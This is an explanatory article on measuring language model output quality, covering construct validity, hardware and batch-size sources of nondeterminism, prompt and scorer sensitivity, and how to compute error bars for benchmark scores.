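# Measuring the Quality of Language Model Outputs: Reproducibility, Interpretability and Scale

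## What does it mean to measure the quality of a model's output?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, and people use it for tasks such as answering questions, writing software and summarizing records. Evaluation turns a model's outputs into numbers that support a claim about quality or ability, such as that one model reasons better than another or that a system is good enough for a hospital to use. Developers rely on these numbers to decide what to release, companies to decide what to buy, and governments to assess risks.

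Measuring output quality is mechanical for some kinds of software. A spam filter has two possible outputs, and once someone has labelled the test messages, any two evaluators will compute the same accuracy from the same predictions. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, uses this comparison to explain why language models are harder to evaluate. A language model can produce text of almost any length, many different texts can be good answers to one request, and a text can be good in one respect and poor in another. The evaluator therefore has to decide what "good" means before measuring anything. The way a model writes adds a more basic complication.

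### How a model produces an answer

Language models work in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The *Glossary* in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models puts a token at about 3.5 English characters, so a 150-word summary is roughly 250 tokens. The model produces tokens one at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

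A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 the formula leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Sebastian Raschka gives an example with five candidate tokens whose probabilities are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 keeps their order but changes the probabilities to about 0.734, 0.183, 0.066, 0.014 and 0.003. Raising it to 2 reduces the leading token's probability to about 0.35. Each token drawn becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one, so a single different draw early on can lead to a different answer.

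Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a test is repeatable. The temperature formula is undefined at zero because it would require dividing by zero, but many systems treat the setting as an instruction to choose the most likely token every time. Even then, Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs. Developers can no longer adjust the temperature of the strongest current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra has no mode without reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit the setting. Pozo Ramos reports in the programming reference entry *temperature* that Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators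 therefore cannot turn off the randomness in these models' outputs and have to measure it.

### From an item to a score

An evaluation starts from items, each of which is one test question or task together with whatever the evaluator needs to score the answer. For example, an item might pair the question "What is the capital of Wisconsin?" with the reference answer "Madison". Evaluation software puts the question into a prompt, the full text that goes to the model, perhaps with an instruction to reply in one word. The model returns an output. A scorer, the procedure that turns an output into a score, compares the output with the reference and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Other scorers are programs that run a check, or people or language models that read the output. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring them. If the model earns a 1 on 410 of 500 items, its average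 score is 0.82, or 82 percent.

Each of these steps involves a choice that can change the score. Without the one-word instruction, the model may well reply "The capital is Madison", and a strict string comparison would mark this correct answer as wrong. The score would then fall below 82 percent even though the model was no worse at identifying capitals.

The larger choice is what the 82 percent is supposed to measure. Psychologists use the word "construct" for the quality or ability that a tester wants to measure, such as reasoning, helpfulness or knowledge of geography. Evaluators can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from the model's answers, and that inference can be wrong even if every answer is scored correctly.

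### Four levels between an idea and a number

Social scientists have long had the same difficulty measuring democracy, ideology and media bias, which are all abstract and disputed. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Position* that AI evaluators borrow the social scientists' method, and they adapt a framework that Adcock and Collier published in political science in 2001. The framework separates four levels and links them by four processes.

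Measurement starts with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word like "quality". Systematization narrows this to an explicit definition, the systematized concept. The definition must connect the concept to things that can be observed, name a variable (an indicator) for each of them, and specify how the indicators combine. Operationalization turns the definition into measurement instruments, such as guidelines for human markers, scoring programs and formulas for averaging. Application means using the instruments on a set of outputs to produce measurements. During interrogation, the evaluators ask whether the instruments and measurements are valid, and revise the definition or the instruments if they are not.

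Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, says more bluntly that there is "little to no systematization" in between. One of their examples is a pair of widely used stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both give a general definition of a stereotype but left paid online workers to decide whether a true generalization about a group counts as one. Another example is a pair of benchmarks that people cite as tests of mathematical reasoning. The creators of MATH had problem-solving in mind, while those of FrontierMath were thinking of contributions to mathematical research. Wallach and colleagues concede that there was some light but incomplete systematization in this case.

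The charge rests on selected cases and on earlier critics, so it shows that well-known tests have this fault but not how many do. Official advice has nevertheless moved in the same direction. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, asks outside evaluators to define the construct precisely and in advance, because the definition limits what anyone may claim from the results. Wallach and colleagues add that a written definition in plain words lets doctors and patients who cannot read evaluation code object to it.

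### One discharge note, two definitions of quality

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarize discharge notes, which record a patient's stay and the care needed afterward. The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps come from the framework.

The background concept is the quality of a summary, which could mean that the summary is accurate, complete, short, easy for a patient to read, or tactful about bad news. The hospital defines quality more narrowly, as the extent to which a summary correctly gives the family doctor the facts needed for the patient's further care. Its two indicators are coverage, which is the number of key facts, out of ten, that the summary states correctly, and the number of false statements, which are those that contradict the note or have no basis in it. The hospital scores each summary as coverage minus twice the number of false statements.

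The instruments are a list of key facts, a marking guideline and a spreadsheet. Two doctors read each note and list its ten key facts: the reason for admission, the diagnosis, the treatment on the ward, three changes of medication, an allergy, a test result still to come, the date of the next appointment, and the symptoms that should bring the patient back. The guideline tells the markers how to treat doubtful cases, such as a summary that gives a drug's dose but not how often to take it. The spreadsheet applies the formula and averages the scores over all notes.

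The hospital has to choose notes before anyone can apply the instruments. Wallach and colleagues treat this as a separate decision because it determines how far the result generalizes. If the hospital draws 200 notes at random from last year's discharges, the average describes summaries of that hospital's ordinary notes. It provides little support for claims about a children's hospital or about the hardest notes.

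Summaries A and B cover the same note, which contains ten facts. Summary A states nine correctly but gives the dose of apixaban, a blood thinner, as 5 milligrams instead of 2.5, so its score is 9 − 2 = 7. Summary B contains no false statements but omits the reason for admission, the ward treatment, the appointment and the warning symptoms. Its score is 6, so A is better.

That ranking makes sense if the family doctor has the full note on file and uses the summary to navigate it. A second hospital, whose family doctors receive only the summary and prescribe from it, could reasonably define quality as safety for a reader who sees nothing else. Under its rule, any false statement about a drug reduces the score to zero. Summary A then scores 0 and B still scores 6, so B is better. Neither hospital is wrong, because they are measuring different constructs, but a table that reported both results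 as "summary quality" would hide the disagreement.

Averaging can also hide serious failures. Under the first hospital's rule, a model that scores 7 on every note has the same average as one that scores 8 on nine notes in ten and −2 on the tenth, where it states four facts correctly and makes three false statements. For this reason, Sebastian Raschka prefers separate scores for each criterion, with explicit checks for serious failures, to a single number for quality.

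### Reliability and validity

A scorer's reliability is easy to confuse with its construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree, while construct validity is the degree to which scores are evidence about what the test is meant to measure. For example, two scorers might each mark the same four summaries twice, where the quality of each summary is somehow already known. One scorer is a program that gives more points to longer summaries, and the other is a doctor who is in a hurry.

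| Summary | Known quality | Word counter, first and second pass | Doctor, first and second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3, 3 | 7, 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7, 7 | 5, 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 9, 9 | 1, 2 |

The word counter gives each summary the same mark on each pass but puts the summaries in exactly the wrong order, so repeating the marking doesn't help. The doctor's marks shift by one or two points between passes, but the order is right both times, and averaging the two passes brings every mark to within half a point of the known quality. Some reliability is still necessary, because marks that changed completely between passes could not be evidence of quality.

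*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the related point that reliable benchmarks are not the goal in themselves. It also lists contamination (test items appearing in a model's training data) as a threat to reliability. Under the narrower definition of reliability used here, contamination mainly damages validity, because a model that has memorized the answers will get the same high score every time.

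Real evaluators have no column of known quality, because an abstract concept has no agreed set of correct scores to check against. They have to collect indirect evidence instead, and Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds. For the discharge summaries, a doctor can say whether the scoring looks reasonable (face validity), and a patient can object that it leaves out readability (content validity). The scores should agree with those from another, already validated instrument (convergent validity) and should not simply track something else, such as length (discriminant validity). They should fit what people already know, perhaps that muddled notes lead to worse summaries (hypothesis validity), and help predict outside events, such as how often family doctors ring the ward for clarification (predictive validity). Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring at all. For example, developers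 may stop caring about plain wording if it earns no points.

### Three demands on a method

A method of evaluation has to satisfy more than validity if many people are to use its results.

A measurement should be reproducible, meaning that others can obtain the same result within a stated error. If one team reports a score of 82 percent, give or take 3 points, a second team's score of 81 percent would support that result and a score of 65 percent would contradict it. The second team can only try to reproduce the result if the first has recorded the exact prompt, model version, sampling settings, length limit and number of attempts per item. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as validity, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

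The method should also be interpretable, meaning that the score supports a stated claim. (Research on "interpretability" uses the word differently, for the study of the computations inside a model.) In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) points out that naming the capital of Laos from memory is different from picking it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. A high score on a multiple-choice test supports the claim that a model can select correct answers, but further evidence is needed to show that it could supply them without being given options.

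Finally, the method should be scalable, so that cost and human labour grow slowly with the number of outputs and models. If the hospital compares ten models on 200 notes and samples five summaries per note from each model, it has 10,000 summaries to mark. At six minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours of a doctor's time, and every further model adds 100 hours. The lists of key facts scale much better because the doctors write them once and use them for every model.

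These demands can conflict, most clearly in exact-match scoring. It costs almost nothing, and the same output always receives the same mark. But no two people write the same 150 words, so requiring each summary to match a doctor's reference version would fail practically all of them. To use exact matching, the hospital would have to change the task and ask, say, what dose of apixaban the patient went home with. The score would be repeatable, but it would measure whether the model can find a dose in a document, not whether it omits allergies or invents diagnoses when it writes a summary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators who decide to automate may drift towards constructs that machines can score easily. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends automated benchmarks particularly where time and expertise are short, and accepts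 that they cannot meet every objective.

Evaluators can partly solve this problem by splitting the task. A program can check a dose or a date, while a person or a judge model (a language model that scores outputs) assesses the rest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to check any automated scorer against human judgements on a representative sample. A doctor would need 30 hours to judge a sample of 300 from the hospital's 10,000 summaries.

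## Why does the same test give different scores when it is run again?

A team that runs the same benchmark twice on the same model may get 82 percent one day and 80 percent the next. Random sampling accounts for part of the difference. But scores also change when evaluators turn the randomness off, and they can change far more when a second team sends the same questions in its own format. The causes range from how a chip rounds numbers to how a team's code reads an answer.

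### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Because each result is rounded to fit, the order in which the numbers are added can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits can get two different answers for 1,000 + 4 + 4, whose true sum is 1,008. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

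Language models run on binary versions of the same scheme. BF16, a common format, keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time therefore leaves it at 1, but adding them together first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. In FP32 both orders give the same result. A model performs billions of additions for every token, so there are many chances for the order to matter.

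### Other people's requests can change an answer

The order changes with the number of requests a server is processing at once. The server groups many users' requests into a batch and runs them on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain many cores. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. In the three-digit example, a single core working from left to right gets 1,000. Two cores, one holding the 1,000 and the other adding the 4s, get 1,010. The same request can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic depending on how busy the server is.

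This explanation comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer. The company pointed out that the kernels that run language models almost never depend on which parallel core finishes first, although many engineers had blamed that unpredictable order, and that a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives the same result every time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) supports this account. Its experiments produced identical bits whenever the chip type, the software, the number format and the division of the model among chips stayed the same, though changes in batch size could still alter the results. A server would therefore give identical outputs if it received the same set of requests at the same moments, which no individual user can arrange.

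### One changed token alters the rest

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because one token is far more probable than the others. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities repeatedly on four models and several kinds of chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. Rounding can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, but on a different hardware setup "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64. At temperature 0 the software picks the most probable token, so the two answers continued with different words.

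Because the model computes each token from all the text before it, the answers diverge after the first differing token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, then repeated them while new requests kept arriving at the server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first mismatch. In most answers, the second mismatch followed almost immediately.

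Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating a request often changes the output, even at temperature 0. It sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct outputs, the most frequent of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

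A scorer would accept either birthplace because both are correct, so scores vary less than texts do. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server altered the answers to 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, or 2.5 percent. This can shift the overall score by at most 2.5 points, and probably shifts it by less, because some changes turn wrong answers into right ones.

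### How much hardware can move a score

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores directly. They tested four small open models, two of them reasoning models that write out long chains of thought, on five benchmarks of mathematics and programming. They ran each model at temperature 0 under twelve setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 or 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32 requests). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve setups, in percentage points, for two of the benchmarks.

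| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's often-quoted "up to 9%" variation in accuracy comes from the first figure. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.33 points, and 9.15 points is a little under three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by about one point. The reasoning models varied more on AIME'24 because they write much longer answers, which contain more near ties. Their answers to a single problem varied in length by about 9,000 tokens between setups, which matters for claims that a new method shortens a model's reasoning.

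The last column shows how much precision helps. On MATH500, more than 90 percent of the first model's answers diverged between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. But FP32 doubles both memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores a model's weights (the numbers set by training) in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 percent of answers diverged, and memory use was 34 percent lower than with full FP32. They recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature 0. For evaluators with enough computing power for many runs, they recommend sampling at a higher temperature and reporting the average accuracy, average answer length and error bars.

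The paper, published at NeurIPS as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, also argues that rounding makes such sampled averages less stable, but the evidence for this is weaker. On AIME'24, the first model's average varied across six setups in BF16 by 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem and by 0.4 with 64. Sampling chance alone could produce differences of that size, and with 64 samples FP32 did worse than BF16. The results do support the advice to average over many runs.

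### Fixing the order, and what it costs

Higher precision makes rounding errors too small to matter in most cases. Thinking Machines Lab instead kept the order of addition the same. A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up the numbers for one request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For example, a kernel usually splits 1,000 stored values evenly among the free cores, so four cores get 250 each but five get 200 each, which changes the partial sums. A batch-invariant kernel always cuts the values into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

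Making the kernels deterministic slows them down because they can no longer adapt to the load. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Developers of the two main open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, soon added their own deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang. Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown when they served eleven requests at once and only one needed a repeatable answer. Total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second because the slower kernels applied to the whole batch.

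By late 2026 the slowdown had shrunk. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from software that switches between kernels as the load changes. They fixed those choices in advance and served two models at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used batch-invariant kernels in both training and serving with "minimal performance overhead".

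The built-in deterministic modes also do not always produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw token scores that the same model produced under different conditions, such as other batch sizes, or a long prompt that the server processed in pieces. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode, the scores for Llama-3.1-8B matched in every comparison. For Google's Gemma3-4B, both programs' deterministic modes produced mismatches under every type of variation. A mismatch in the last digits of a score does not necessarily change the text, but an evaluator who needs exact repetition should test the particular model rather than rely on the setting. Batch invariance also applies to only one combination of hardware and software, so a team with a different type of GPU may still get different answers.

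### Seeds, version names and withdrawn models

People who use a model through a company's interface can't control the kernels, and they have often relied on two settings, temperature 0 and a fixed seed. A seed is a number that makes the software repeat the same sequence of random draws, but the probabilities it applies those draws to can still differ between runs. Suppose the software picks "know" whenever the draw is below that token's probability, and the draw is 0.48. With the probabilities in the earlier example, it would pick "know" on the setup where the probability is 0.4975 and another word on the setup where it is 0.4664.

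OpenAI describes outputs with a fixed seed as "mostly" identical. It also returns a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the current model and server configuration. The code changes when the company updates its servers, which may happen a few times a year. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that responses can vary even when both the seed and the fingerprint match. In a 2025 discussion on OpenAI's user forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reported that one interface had marked the seed setting as outdated and that the newer interface did not offer it. The strongest current models do not accept a temperature setting either, so outside evaluators have lost both controls.

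Evaluators may also be testing a different model without knowing it. Some model names are aliases. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to a version named "gpt-5.6-sol". If a company points an alias at a new version, an old test script will run without errors but test the new one. Even when an evaluator changes versions deliberately, the test may change too. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI changed how its interface handles a field for general instructions and how it preserves earlier reasoning when a developer edits a conversation, so the same code may give the model different information.

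The same version of an open model can score differently from one provider to another, because companies may run it differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may compress the weights to save memory, limit the length of the input or make mistakes in the template that wraps each prompt. It recommends running a few items first and investigating any large gap from published scores. Besides the prompt and settings, evaluators should record the provider and the exact version of their own code, and keep the full outputs.

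If a developer withdraws a model and never released its weights, nobody outside the company can run the test again, even with records of the original run. Later researchers can only rescore the outputs that someone saved. Open weights avoid this problem if the team repeating the test also has suitable hardware and software.

### Wording and layout

Even when the test items stay the same, a second team that writes its own code has to decide how to word the instructions, whether to label the options with letters or numbers, and how many worked examples to include. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that trivial changes in capitals, spacing and separators could move one model's score on a task by as much as 76 percentage points. That figure is an extreme case, and the model, LLaMA-2-13B, is long obsolete.

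In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested later models on eight benchmarks, altering the prompts in ways that should not change the right answer. They introduced typos or split words, put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, added irrelevant material such as a persona, or had a language model rephrase the question. A judge model and human experts found that 99.8 percent of the cases examined kept all the information needed to answer.

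The effects differed by model and by type of change. With the worst version of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, typos and similar errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Extra characters around the prompt lowered those two models' scores by less than 2 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 21.6. Rephrasing lowered most models' scores by about a point or less, but GPT-5's fell by 5.7. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models have replaced both commercial systems, so these results don't show how the best models of late 2026 would perform. Letting Claude reason step by step only slightly reduced the average loss from the most damaging word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

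A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63 percent of cases, including cases where models with nearly equal scores swapped places. Some changes left the ranking mostly intact, while changes involving quotation marks and blank lines disturbed it much more.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from the wording. They divided it into two parts:

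total variance = variance of the item averages + average variance within items

Suppose a model answers one item correctly under all four wordings and a second item under two of the four. The item averages are 1 and 0.5, and their variance is 0.0625. The variance within the items is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, or 0.125 on average. Wording therefore accounts for two thirds of the total variance of 0.1875. In the real data, it accounted for around half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the part they assign to wording also contains prediction noise, the variation that appears when a model answers the same prompt again.

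The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also affect the score, and Romanou and colleagues cite several studies that found this effect. For example, a model that tends to choose the first option when it is unsure scores higher on a version of the test that lists many correct answers first.

### The code that reads the answer

In 2023 a dispute over Meta's LLaMA models showed how much the scoring code could affect results. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public leaderboard that included MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Users noticed that the LLaMA models scored well below the figures in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation harness, the software that sends the questions to the model and scores its answers. The company ran the same models through three versions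 of the test: the code from the benchmark's creators, Stanford's HELM, and the harness from the research group EleutherAI that the leaderboard used.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

The prompts differed only in details, such as whether the word "Choices" came before the options, but the scoring differed much more. The original code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability as the model's answer. HELM had the model write its next token and checked whether it was the right letter. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the complete options, letter and text together.

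These rules can score the same question differently. Suppose the correct letter is B and the model's most likely next token is "Zygote", while B is far less likely but still ahead of the other three letters. The original code gives a point and HELM doesn't. Under the EleutherAI rule, the score depends on the probability the model assigns to the text of each option, so a long option can lose because it has more tokens. The choice of rule also affected the ranking, with LLaMA-65B ahead of Falcon-40B in two versions and behind it in the third. Volunteers and EleutherAI then rewrote the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning its leaderboard.

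The scorer may also explain much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve differently worded prompt templates. They scored the results with conventional rules and then with a judge model that decided whether each answer meant the same as the reference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the conventional rule compared the probabilities of the options. Under that rule, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge model, the standard deviation was 0.005. The judge model also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across templates, raising their average correlation from 0.30 to 0.92.

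Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. On the MATH benchmark, a program that recognized equivalent mathematical expressions also gave stable results, about as stable as the judge model's. But some real sensitivity remained. When people checked a sample of the answers, the verdict was the same under all twelve templates for 73 percent of questions, and for only 52 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The average score can therefore stay stable while results on individual questions change in opposite directions.

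The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues varied the wording and layout of the instructions, and Romanou and colleagues also found that rephrasing did little harm to most models. The larger losses in *Brittlebench* came from typos and stray characters. Some of those losses may also come from answers in an unexpected form, which a more tolerant scorer would not penalize. An evaluator who sees a large drop in score after a small format change should read some of the outputs before concluding that the model has become worse at the task.

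### Which kind of agreement a user needs

People use "reproducible" for three different results: identical outputs, equal scores within a stated error, and the same conclusion under a new protocol.

Identical outputs matter to an engineer looking for a bug, or to an inspector who reruns a request to check that a company used the model it claims. Producing them requires fixed software and hardware and batch-invariant kernels. Most evaluators do not need identical outputs, which can make a score look more certain than it is. If a deterministic system answers 15 of 30 problems correctly, it will do so on every run, even though a harmless change of hardware might have produced 13 or 17.

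A second team reproduces a published benchmark score if it uses the same items, prompts and scorer and gets a score that agrees within error, even if individual answers differ. Checking this requires several runs and an estimate of the noise. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether scores of 82 and 80 percent agree.

A buyer usually needs the conclusion to hold when the test protocol changes. If a hospital chooses model A over model B for its discharge summaries, A should still be better when doctors phrase their requests differently and make typing errors. To check this, the hospital has to vary the prompts and perhaps the scorer, because rerunning the original test cannot show it, even if the outputs match exactly.

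### One prompt for all models, or the best prompt for each?

Anyone comparing models must choose whether to give them all a standard prompt or give each its best known prompt. Suppose model A scores 74 percent with the standard prompt and 76 percent with its best known prompt, while model B scores 68 and 81 percent. Model A is better for a user who will send the standard prompt, but model B is better for a company that will spend a week adjusting its prompts. Model B's 81 percent is also the more relevant figure for a government that wants to know what a determined user could get a model to do.

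A fixed prompt takes little effort to use and repeat, and it keeps the evaluator from favouring one model. But it may suit some models better than others, in which case part of the difference in scores comes from the prompt. It is also hard to use exactly the same prompts for every model. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) was intended to replace developers' own figures with comparable ones, but it used the same prompts for every model except Claude.

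Capability elicitation is the search for a model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always score all models the same way, but to choose how uniform the prompts and settings should be based on the purpose of the test. It says that one of the most common and consequential errors in elicitation is adjusting the prompts on the same items that produce the final score. If an evaluator tries twenty equally good prompts on 100 items, one may score 76 percent by luck when the model's true rate is 70 percent.

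To prevent this, the Network suggests dividing the items into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, about 70 to 80 percent for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. On a benchmark of 500 items, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final score, which is therefore less precise than one from all 500. The Network allows a smaller tuning share when items are plentiful. The evaluator should also spend similar effort on every model and report what was tried, since a model given fifty attempts at a better prompt has an advantage over one given five.

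## How large is the uncertainty in a score?

A 2-point gap between scores of 82 and 80 percent is not good evidence of a real difference if chance alone could easily produce it. Evaluators can estimate the effect of chance from results they already have, using formulas that other sciences have used for decades, but few do. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that only 16 percent of 445 papers introducing benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

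### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The uncertainty in a score depends on the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate, called the estimand. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 410 of 500 items right. Its accuracy on these items is exactly 82 percent, but its accuracy on questions of this kind in general is less certain, because another 500 equally suitable questions might have been easier or harder.

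*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Each needs its own interval. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because of prediction noise, the variation between repeated answers. Generalized accuracy is also subject to data noise, the variation from the choice of items.

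Evaluators usually report one average and one error bar without specifying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the usual error bar is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Benchmark accuracy is the right quantity to estimate when the items themselves matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives as examples a driving test with public questions and a list of important open problems. But a claim that one model is "better at programming" concerns tasks outside the benchmark, so it needs the wider interval.

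### The standard error and its two parts

The standard error of an average follows from two facts about variance. If the n items are independent draws from one population, the variance of the summed scores is n times the variance of a single score, Var(s). Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves Var(s)/n. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(Var(s) / n)

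When each item earns 0 or 1, Var(s) equals p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. For an accuracy of 82 percent on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500) = 0.017, or 1.7 points. With enough items, the errors of an average follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, so a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy contains the true value in about 95 percent of repetitions. In this example, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 78.6 to 85.4 percent.

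Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance into data noise and prediction noise. Each score s_i is the sum of x_i, the model's long-run average on that item, and a random deviation with variance σ_i². If the model answers every item K times and the evaluator averages the answers, then

SE² = (Var(x) + E[σ_i²] / K) / n

where E[σ_i²] is the average of σ_i² over the items. Var(x) is the data noise, and only more items can reduce its effect. The second term is the prediction noise, which shrinks as K grows.

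Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 on the hardest items to 1 on the easiest. Var(x) is then 1/12 and the average σ_i² is 1/6, so two thirds of the variance of a single run is prediction noise. The table gives the resulting standard errors, in percentage points, for a benchmark of 500 items.

| Answers per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
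|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 1.49 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 1.29 | 0 |

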